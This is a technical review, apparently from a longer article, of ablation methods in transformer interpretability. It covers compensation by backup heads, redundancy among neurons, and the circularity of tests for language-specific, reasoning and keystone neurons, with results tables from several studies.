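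Freezing heads can also cause other heads to change their outputs. The backups' direct contribution rose by 1.11, yet freezing them lowered the margin by only 0.57, possibly because other heads then suppressed the right name less. Freezing can even raise the margin when a later head simply passes on the signal from $S$, because holding that head at its intact output preserves the signal. Freezing an entire later layer may therefore raise the margin through some heads and lower it through others, so that the effects cancel out.

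A component can change its output in response to a removal only if it is in a later layer, which limits what freezing can show. Two of the three name movers are in layer 9 and the third is in layer 10, while the backups are in layers 9 to 11. A backup in layer 9 therefore cannot respond when the name movers are removed. Removing that backup may still do more damage when the name movers are gone than when they are intact, but only because later layers use its output differently.

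Outside the known backups, co-ablation and freezing agree only weakly. The experimenters compared them head by head in twelve tests, covering four kinds of removed heads. The rank correlation was positive in eleven tests but averaged 0.12. A high co-ablation score is a reason to run the freezing test on a head, but it does not reliably predict the result.

### Testing every subset of a small group

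With only a few neurons, one can test every combination. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of MLP neurons that repeatedly matter on the same prompts. One group contains six neurons, each in a different layer. After the article "an", they promote words that begin with a vowel.

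They tested all 64 subsets of this group on 100 prompts. Throughout, they switched off the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, except for four that matter on many kinds of text. The table gives the average KL divergence from the intact model's prediction.

| Neurons kept from the group | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
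| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing one neuron at a time would suggest that none of the six matters. Even the layer 14 neuron, by far the strongest on its own, isn't needed when the others are present.

Shilov and colleagues call this pattern redundant voting, in which the neurons make unequal but partly interchangeable contributions. It can occur even if no neuron responds to the loss of another. If six neurons all promote the same kind of word and the model is already confident, removing one hardly changes the probabilities, as in the earlier saturated softmax example. Later neurons in the group may also have responded to the loss of earlier ones, but the experiment did not include a freezing test to check this.

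Other groups are much less redundant. In one group that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve MLP neurons and found little sign of redundancy. On the capital-city questions, no pair of neurons interacted by more than the threshold, and adding up the single-neuron effects predicted a subset's effect almost perfectly. On the questions that required two facts, Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from a simpler question, which often made the model give the intermediate answer, such as "Simba" instead of "Scar". Across three models, only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted by more than the threshold. Subsets typically had about 80 percent of the effect that the single-neuron results predicted, whereas redundancy would push this figure above 100 percent.

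The way the neurons were chosen may explain much of the difference. Yavuz picked neurons with large measured or estimated individual effects, while Shilov and colleagues looked for neurons that matter on the same prompts. A redundant neuron has little effect when removed alone, so Yavuz's selection would tend to miss it.

In 17 of the 28 cases where changing all twelve neurons changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. If anything, this is evidence against the subsets being interchangeable, because when one subset was changed, the untouched one did not preserve the right answer.

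The choice of which component to call the original and which to call the substitute can also be arbitrary. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran 75 searches for the connections between heads and MLP blocks that five Pythia models use to copy a sequence. Repeated searches found different sets of connections that did the same computation. When two connections are redundant, a search that discards connections that seem dispensable will keep only one of them, and small differences in the input can determine which.

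### Removing the main induction heads

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) tested how much six models depend on their five clearest induction heads. Each prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model that can copy predicts the second half much better than the first, and the size of this improvement is its induction gain. Wang fixed the heads' outputs at their averages and measured how much of the gain disappeared.

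The experiment also removed a larger group of heads, chosen because their weights suggested they were closely connected. The table shows the percentage of the gain that was lost. The last column is for removing as many random heads from outside the group as there are in the whole group.

| Model | Five induction heads | Rest of the group | Whole group | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.4 |
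| GPT-2 Medium | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 2.9 |

Removing the five heads destroyed between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the gain, depending on the model. The GPT-Neo results are hard to interpret because removing random heads also did severe damage.

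Wang describes the two larger GPT-2 models as extreme cases of compensation. But five heads make up 3.5 percent of the heads in GPT-2 Small and only 0.7 percent in GPT-2 Large, so the larger model may have more heads that already did the same job. The experiment did not measure whether the remaining heads changed.

In GPT-2 Medium, removing the whole group destroyed 13.3 percentage points more of the model's copying ability than the combined losses from removing each of its two parts separately, as one would expect from redundancy. In GPT-2 Small, removing the whole group destroyed 39 points less than the combined losses. This is partly a ceiling effect, because those losses add up to 133.7 percent and a model can hardly lose more than 100 percent. Induction heads also rely on earlier heads that record which token came before, so breaking either step is enough to disrupt copying.

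The clearest redundancy in GPT-2 Small is outside the five heads, among the other 25 in the group. Removing only L4H11, a head that attends to the previous token, destroyed 1.9 percent of the gain, and removing only the other 24 destroyed 13.5 percent. Removing all 25 destroyed 72.9 percent.

### Cost and missed combinations

Conditional Co-Ablation needs two runs per candidate, plus two that all candidates share. Gong and colleagues scored the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B in 360 seconds on one GPU with 48 prompts. At that speed, scoring all 131,072 coordinates of the heads' outputs would take about 13 hours for each removed set.

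Testing combinations quickly becomes impractical. Removing each of the 8.6 billion pairs of coordinates once would take nearly 50 years at that speed. Testing every subset of a group of 20 neurons would take about two days, and a group of 30 would take about six years.

Testing candidates one at a time also misses duplicated backups. Suppose B and C can each fully replace A. Once A is removed, removing either B or C alone does nothing because the other is still there, so both score zero. Only removing them together shows that the model depends on them. The backups in GPT-2 Small overlap less than this. With the name movers removed, the effects of removing the eight backups one at a time added up to 0.82, while removing all eight together had an effect of 1.02.

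An alternative that takes less computation is to remove growing numbers of neurons and see whether the damage per neuron increases. Wang did this with the MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small whose weights connect most strongly to the induction heads. Removing 100 neurons reduced the induction gain by 0.6 percent, removing 300 reduced it by 3.4 percent, and removing 1,000 reduced it by 19.5 percent. The damage per neuron more than tripled, even though the neurons added to the larger sets had weaker connections. Redundancy could explain this pattern, which would not normally appear if each neuron independently contributed a small share of the gain.

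### A procedure for attention neurons

The same tests can be applied to a set $S$ of attention neurons in one layer:

1. **Measure the direct change.** Choose the neurons on one set of texts and test them on another. Zero them, then repeat with values from similar inputs. Compare the attention outputs after the output projection, including their lengths.
2. **Measure the behavior.** Record the fall in the margin and compare it with norm-matched random neurons. If the effect is too small to measure, use a larger set. Yavuz found 16-bit arithmetic too coarse for single-neuron effects and switched to 32-bit for one of the two experiments.
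3. **Remove candidates after $S$.** Start with whole heads and groups of MLP neurons, in the same layer as well as later ones. Compare the damage with what the same removal does in the intact model. Test candidates in groups too, to catch duplicated backups, and then split the groups that matter into smaller parts.
4. **Freeze candidates after $S$.** Include later components whose contribution to the right answer rose, even if co-ablation missed them. Freezing an untouched head in the same layer should change nothing, which makes it a useful check on the code.
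5. **Run controls.** Repeat steps 3 and 4 after removing a matched set of other neurons instead of $S$. Also repeat them with the normalization factors fixed and with $S$ at half strength.

Interactions between query and key neurons need careful interpretation because, in the basic attention design, removing query neuron $k$ has the same effect as removing key neuron $k$ of the same head. Their interaction is therefore negative whenever the removal does damage, even though neither neuron has become irrelevant to the task.

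The next table shows what each explanation predicts. "Extra damage" means more than the same removal causes in the intact model.

| Explanation | Output similarity | Behavior without $S$ | Removing candidates after $S$ | Freezing candidates after $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle neurons | 1, with no change in length | Unchanged | No extra damage | No effect |
| Small share | High | Slightly worse | No extra damage | Little or no effect |
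| Static redundancy | High or low | Little change | Extra damage | No effect |
| Compensation by a backup | High or low, but the output must change | Partly or fully preserved | Extra damage | Further damage |
| Compensation by weaker opposition | High or low, but the output must change | Partly or fully preserved | Little damage, though the same removal helps the intact model | Further damage |
| Needed and not replaced | High or low | Clearly worse | No extra damage | No further damage |

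Output similarity can rule out a reaction when the output is completely unchanged, but otherwise it hardly narrows down the explanation. Most of the evidence for an explanation comes from co-ablation and freezing.

Results will often fit more than one row. In GPT-2 Small, removing the name movers led to both kinds of compensation at once, and the backups in layer 9 could not have reacted to any of the removed heads. A test can also find no extra damage because it left out the right component or removed only one of two duplicates. Compensation would then look like a small share.

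## What the test can say about specialised neurons

Researchers often switch off neurons they believe are specialised, for instance in French or in multi-step reasoning. If the attention output then barely changes, the label could be wrong or other neurons could have taken over. Whether the result supports either explanation depends on how the neurons were labelled, because the usual selection method already measures how much each neuron changes its layer's output.

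### How a neuron gets its label

*How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, from 2024, describes a method that several later studies adopted. It runs the model on texts of one kind and keeps every neuron whose removal changes an internal vector by at least a fixed amount on every text. Let $h_i$ be the input to layer $i$ on text $c$, $T_i$ the intact layer, and $T_i^{\setminus N}$ the same layer with neuron $N$ set to zero. The neuron's score is

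$$\mathrm{Imp}(N\mid c) = \lVert T_i^{\setminus N}(h_i) - T_i(h_i)\rVert_2,$$

and the neurons for a language with texts $\mathcal{C}$ are

$$\{N : \mathrm{Imp}(N\mid c) \ge \epsilon \ \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C}\}.$$

Switching off every neuron in turn would take too long, so the method has a parallel version. For value neurons, it calculates each neuron's contribution to the output directly. For query neurons, it subtracts the neuron's term from the attention scores and compares the weights before and after:

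$$\mathrm{Imp}(W_Q[:,k]\mid c) \approx \left\lVert \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T - Q[:,k]K[:,k]^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right) - \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\right\rVert_2.$$

Key neurons get the same formula, which measures only the change in attention weights, on the grounds that larger changes in the weights tend to go with larger changes in the output. But if attention moves between two tokens with the same value vector, the weights change and the output doesn't. These scores are also in different units from those of value neurons. One token's weights can change by at most $\sqrt{2}$, while a value neuron's contribution has no upper limit, so a single threshold treats the two kinds of neuron differently.

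Chen and colleagues fix the units by multiplying the change in the weights by the value matrix. They define importance as a change in the model's final output, but their parallel version uses the change in the neuron's own layer as a stand-in, so the score cannot include how later layers respond. Cui and colleagues use the same definition of importance for neurons involved in reasoning. Claims about safety-related neurons rely on the same kind of score, so the same cautions apply.

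The selection rule doesn't compare one kind of text with another, so a neuron can pass the threshold on every French sentence because it scores high on all text. To find neurons specific to French, researchers have to remove the ones also selected for other languages. A tiny difference in scores can then determine the label. With a threshold of 1, a neuron that scores 1.01 on French and 0.99 on English counts as French only.

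Requiring a neuron to pass on every text makes the result depend partly on chance. Suppose a neuron passes on 99.9 percent of sentences in both French and English, and is tested on 1,000 sentences in each language, the number that Chen and colleagues sampled. If the sentences are independent, it has a 37 percent chance of passing on all 1,000 in a given language. The test would classify it as French but not English 23 percent of the time, even though it treats the two languages alike.

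### Why chosen neurons score lower than random ones

For value neurons, the selection score and output similarity are nearly the same measurement. Before the output projection, each value neuron has its own coordinate, so the squared scores add up. If $S$ is the set of removed neurons and $Y$ contains the layer's outputs for all tokens of a text,

$$\frac{\lVert Y - Y'\rVert}{\lVert Y\rVert} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{k\in S}\mathrm{Imp}_k^2}}{\lVert Y\rVert}.$$

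The left side is the relative L2 change, and its square is the share $f$ that determines the cosine similarity. A minimum score for each chosen neuron therefore sets a maximum for the similarity.

Suppose a token's output has 4,096 coordinates with an average squared size of 1, and a researcher keeps neurons with a size of at least 3. Twenty neurons that just meet this threshold account for $20 \times 9 = 180$ of the total squared length of 4,096, so removing them gives a cosine similarity of 0.978. Removing twenty neurons of average squared size, which account for only 20, gives 0.998. The researcher could have predicted this gap from the threshold without running the ablation.

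Testing on new French sentences would give almost the same result. It would confirm that neurons with large outputs on one batch of French also have large outputs on the next, but it would not show what the model uses them for. The gap is therefore not independent evidence of specialisation. The 0.978 is not evidence of takeover either, since no other neuron in the example changes.

Scores for query and key neurons don't sum this neatly, but the comparison is circular for them too, because the method selects them by how much they shift attention. The comparison is less circular after the output projection, which the value scores don't include.

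### Making the comparison less circular

The easiest improvement is to test on held-out inputs, which should come from a different source and include other languages or tasks. Chen and colleagues selected neurons using web text from the OSCAR collection. They measured perplexity on the same data according to their main text, but on "a similar set of sentences" according to their appendix. If the sentences were the same, some of the damage could be specific to those sentences.

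Testing the selected neurons on held-out inputs removes the effect of chance in selecting them, but the test still measures the quantity used to select them. A behavioral measure, such as the log-probability of the right answer, avoids this problem. A neuron can change the attention output a lot without affecting the answer, so the selection no longer guarantees the result.

A large enough disturbance can damage behavior whatever information it removes, so the random controls should be norm-matched. In the example, that means removing 180 average neurons instead of 20. The size of the change then could not explain any difference in how well the model handles French.

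The main studies mostly use behavioral measures, but their controls are weaker:

| Study | How it chose neurons | What it measured | What the random control matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* | Change in the layer's output or attention weights | Summaries and benchmark accuracy | Number, and in some tests layers |
| Chen and colleagues | Change in the layer's output | Perplexity | Number |
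| Cui and colleagues | Change in the output embedding | Benchmark accuracy | Number, layer and matrix |

None of these controls uses neurons matched to the chosen ones by how much they change the output. Comparing a few neurons that have large effects with the same number that have small effects shows that the chosen neurons matter, which is a much weaker result than showing that they matter specifically for French.

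### Language neurons

The 2024 experiments used Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, which have 32 layers each. The experimenters used web text to select attention and MLP neurons, then tested the models on summarizing news in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Removing the selected neurons, about 0.13 percent of the total, lowered Vicuna's average score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, from 26.6 to 0.37. Mistral's fell from 25.8 to 0.21. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left the scores at 26.7 and 25.7.

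The model clearly depended on something these neurons supplied, and nothing else made up for the loss. This does not establish whether the neurons were specific to a language. The next table gives Vicuna's reading comprehension accuracy, in percent, after one language's neurons were removed from either the first eight layers or the middle layers. The intact model scored 57.5 in English.

| Neurons removed | English | Own language, intact | Own language, after removal |
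|---|---|---|---|
| German, first eight layers | 55.7 | 50.3 | 40.7 |
| Chinese, first eight layers | 57.7 | 55.7 | 44.9 |
| Spanish, first eight layers | 56.1 | 55.7 | 52.4 |
| German, middle layers | 48.3 | 50.3 | 41.7 |
| Chinese, middle layers | 45.0 | 55.7 | 45.4 |
| Spanish, middle layers | 29.5 | 55.7 | 28.6 |

In the early layers, removing neurons mostly hurt performance in the language they were named after. In the middle layers, removing the "Spanish" neurons lowered scores by 28 points in English and 27 in Spanish. The paper attributes this to the model solving problems in English whatever the language of the question. The selection rule may also have picked neurons that matter for all text, and under either explanation "Spanish" is the wrong name for these middle-layer neurons.

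The experimenters set the boundary at eight layers because removing the neurons up to that point hurt Chinese reading comprehension most and English least. With a boundary at six layers, Chinese accuracy would have been 55.1, almost unchanged. The Chinese result therefore partly reflects this tuning, and the German result is better evidence of selectivity.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues extended the method to 20 models and six languages. They call a neuron shared if it passes for all six. Under their formula, every other neuron that passes for French is exclusive to French, so an "exclusive" neuron can pass for as many as five of the six languages. Each group made up roughly 0.3 percent of a model's neurons.

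Within a series of similar models, the ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rose along with multilingual ability, with an average correlation of 0.92. Some of these series contain only three models, though, and three points often line up by chance. To compare the importance of the two groups for a language, they divided the increase in perplexity per shared neuron by the increase per exclusive neuron:

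$$\mathrm{Imp}^{\ell} = \frac{\Delta\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{shared}} / |\mathcal{N}_{\text{shared}}|}{\Delta\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{exclusive}} / |\mathcal{N}_{\text{exclusive}}|}.$$

This ratio exaggerates large differences because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. If removing one group raises the loss by 1 and removing an equally large group raises it by 10, the ratio is about 12,800. The reported finding that shared neurons in recent models matter "several orders of magnitude" more could therefore reflect a much smaller difference in loss. Shared neurons did matter more in those models, but the ratio is a poor measure of how much more.

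### Unequal damage as a test of specificity

*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) defines a neuron as language-specific if removing it hurts the model's performance in the target language more than in others. The paper studies MLP neurons in Llama-2-7B, so its results don't carry over directly to attention. Le and Li estimated each neuron's contribution by tracing predictions backward through the network, and kept neurons whose contributions were unusually concentrated in a few texts of the target language. They then zeroed each language's set of neurons and tested the model on multiple-choice questions in three languages.

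| Neurons removed | English (%) | Chinese (%) | Vietnamese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| English set | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Chinese set | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Vietnamese set | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random, as many as the English set | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| Random, as many as the Chinese set | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| Random, as many as the Vietnamese set | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |

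The method worked best for Vietnamese, where removing the Vietnamese set lowered accuracy by 14.9 points, compared with 10.6 in English and 6.5 in Chinese. It failed for Chinese, since removing the Chinese set lowered Chinese accuracy by 1.6 points, about half as much as removing random neurons did, and lowered Vietnamese accuracy by more. The paper nevertheless describes its sets as consistently more language-specific than random ones.

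Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets 25 percent. Relative to that level, removing the English set destroyed 53 percent of the model's English ability and 75 percent of its Vietnamese ability. English lost the most raw points, but comparing raw points across tests of different difficulty can make a general disturbance look like a specific one.

The clearest evidence of selectivity comes from a second model. Le and Li took the neurons selected for Vietnamese in the base model and removed the same ones from the chat version. Vietnamese accuracy fell by 12.0 points, English by 2.9 and Chinese by 2.2. This comparison has no random control, but removing random neurons would be unlikely to affect the three languages so unequally.

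### Reasoning neurons in text and vision models

Cui and colleagues looked for neurons that language models and vision-language models both use for reasoning. They ran the models on mathematics problems together with the models' own worked solutions, and applied the threshold separately to each model. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 6,312 neurons passed the threshold in at least one model, and 4,703 of these (74.5 percent) passed in both. The two models are variants of the same language model, so much of the overlap may be inherited from it.

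The shared neurons were concentrated in the key matrices in nearly all layers, with the value matrices second. The scoring could produce this pattern even if reasoning does not depend especially on keys. In the basic attention design, matching query and key neurons should get the same score, so any imbalance must come from a departure from that design. Qwen2.5 departs from it by using grouped-query attention, where each key neuron serves several heads, so key neurons would pass the threshold more easily whatever the task.

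Removing the shared neurons reduced accuracy on MathVista to 0.0. Cui and colleagues conclude that the neurons are necessary for reasoning and specific to it. The result is better evidence that they are necessary than that they are specific. MathVista includes multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score above zero, so the ablated models had probably stopped giving usable answers. Showing that the neurons are specific to reasoning would require a task that involves no reasoning and that the models can still do after the removal.

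### Keystone neurons

*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (May 2026) reports on neurons that seem to matter for everything. The experimenters chose them by how active they were, not by how much removing them changed an output. They gave each model four prompts (general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a question in Chinese) and listed the neurons that were among the most active in their matrix on all four. They then removed growing numbers of neurons from the top of this list and measured accuracy. The paper calls the resulting small sets keystone neurons.

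Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 90 of them, spread over its attention and MLP matrices. The table compares removing them with removing other neurons.

| Intervention | General knowledge (%) | Mathematics (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 49.6 | 11.8 |
| Remove 90 keystone neurons | 0 | 0 | 522 |
| Remove equally many neurons with large weights | 67.6 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| Remove 1,408 random neurons | 70.5 | 47.8 | 12.0 |
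| Remove 14,272 random neurons | 49.7 | 13.0 | 19.0 |
| Remove 43,136 random neurons | 21.4 | 0 | 142 |
| Remove 71,936 random neurons | 18.6 | 0 | 447 |
| Remove 144,064 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 7,910 |
| Replace 90 keystone neurons with ordinary ones | 0 | 0 | 3,647 |

The number of random neurons that must be switched off to match the effect of switching off the 90 depends on the measure. It takes about 480 times as many to reduce the mathematics score to zero, about 800 times as many to reach a similar perplexity, and 1,600 times as many to reduce the general knowledge score to zero. This sweep is close to a control matched for size of effect, because it includes random sets large enough to do comparable damage. A complete match would also require knowing how much each set changed the layers' outputs.

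A score of zero on multiple-choice questions again suggests that the model stopped producing valid answers. In Qwen3-8B, removing the keystone neurons also reduced its scores on all four benchmarks to zero, but perplexity rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. The model could still predict ordinary text fairly well, so it had lost less of its ability than the zeros suggest.

Replacing each keystone neuron with a randomly chosen neuron from the same layer and matrix made performance collapse completely in both Llama and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Llama, perplexity was seven times as high as after zeroing, which suggests that the replacements added misleading signals as well as removing the original ones.

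The result rules out the idea that each position needs only a typical signal from its layer, but it does not show that the rest of the model lacks the missing information. Later weights are tuned to a particular signal at each position, so almost any other signal there would be wrong, even if a neuron elsewhere carried the right one. Replacing 90 ordinary neurons in the same way would show how much damage the procedure itself causes.

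Fixing the keystone neurons at a constant value did not help either. Accuracy was zero whether the constant was each neuron's average over a response or its value at the first generated token. In Yavuz's capital-city experiment, by contrast, mean ablation of nearly constant MLP neurons had almost no effect. Keystone neurons also vary little relative to their average, but their averages are large. A neuron that averages 100 and varies by 5 percent still moves by 5, which may be more than another neuron's entire output.

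### Necessary, sufficient, selective, irreplaceable

Calling neurons "specialized" or "critical" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own experiment.

| Claim about a set of neurons | Experiment | Why high similarity does not refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary: the behavior suffers without them | Remove them and measure the behavior | Later layers may depend on the small part that changed |
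| Sufficient: their output can bring about the behavior | Insert their output where it was missing | Removing neurons does not test what adding them does |
| Selective: this behavior suffers more than others | Remove them and compare several behaviors | A score on one kind of text contains no comparison |
| Irreplaceable: no other component can do their job | Remove them, then test possible substitutes | The layer computes its output before later layers can respond |

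The $(10,0,1)$ example illustrates the first row, since deleting the only coordinate that mattered left the similarity at 0.995. An output that stays exactly the same at every token would show that the neurons aren't necessary, but only for the inputs tested. Comparing similarity on French and English text doesn't settle whether the neurons are selective either, because a lower score on French may only mean that they are more active on French text.

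Kadir and colleagues, in October 2026, tested the first three claims separately for attention heads, using their task of copying an address from a record in the prompt. Let $x^E$ be a prompt that asks for the address and $x^C$ one that contains the same record but asks for the website's category. With $y^*$ for the first token of the right address and $O_h$ for head $h$'s output, necessity and sufficiency are

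$$N(h) = \log p(y^*\mid x^E) - \log p(y^*\mid x^E;\, O_h \leftarrow O_h^C),$$

$$S(h) = \log p(y^*\mid x^C;\, O_h \leftarrow O_h^E) - \log p(y^*\mid x^C).$$

The arrow means that the head's output at the last token comes from the other prompt. Selectivity is the damage on the copying task from zeroing the head, minus the average damage on three other tasks. Kadir and colleagues kept between one and nine heads per model and tested them together, alongside the same number of random heads.

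| Model | Necessity, chosen heads | Necessity, random heads | Sufficiency, chosen heads | Sufficiency, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.103 | −0.003 | 9.35 | −1.03 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.020 | 0.001 | 2.04 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.22 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 3.33 | −0.45 |

In the last two models, inserting the heads' output made the address more likely, but disrupting the same heads did no measurable harm. Other heads might have carried the same information. The test also had little room to show harm, because some of the models were almost certain of the answer. In Qwen3-8B, the answer's log-probability was −0.0001, a probability of 99.99 percent. The lack of measurable harm is therefore weak evidence that other heads carried the same information, and no evidence that they changed in response to the disruption.

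A sufficiency score of 9.35 means that the address became about 11,500 times as likely, but it could still be improbable if it started out improbable enough. Cui and colleagues' amplification experiment has a similar limit. They strengthened single neurons and counted which words the model then produced. Strengthening one MLP neuron led to words about algebra and arithmetic, and strengthening another led to words about shapes, but these counts don't show whether the model reasoned better.

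Kadir and colleagues' heads were less selective than their name suggests, because they also helped carry other fields from the record, such as a device's hardware address. Before the final filter, a detector that used 20 heads per model was nearly perfect on held-out data, but it also responded to every question about an address when the prompt contained no record. Filtering the heads fixed this in the three Qwen models but not in the two Gemma models. Ordinary held-out examples could not have revealed the problem, because none asked for an address without supplying a record.

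In Qwen3-8B, the most damaging single coordinate of a head's output reached an AUC of 0.665, which is above chance. But random coordinates, used as a control, averaged 0.633 within the same head and 0.728 across all the candidate heads, so the chosen coordinate was no better a detector than an arbitrary one.

The hardest claim to test is that a component is irreplaceable. If a behavior collapses after an ablation, the rest of the model did not take over well enough in that run. Another component might still be able to do the job after rescaling or retraining, and the collapse might come from a misleading replacement value. Kadir and colleagues' second search, which removed heads cumulatively, found a set of 20 heads that did as much damage as the set from the first search but shared only three to five heads with it. Damage alone therefore doesn't identify a unique set of components. The keystone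 replacement tests whether ordinary neurons work in the same positions. A test of takeover would instead leave those positions empty and use the co-ablation and freezing tests to look for a restored signal elsewhere.
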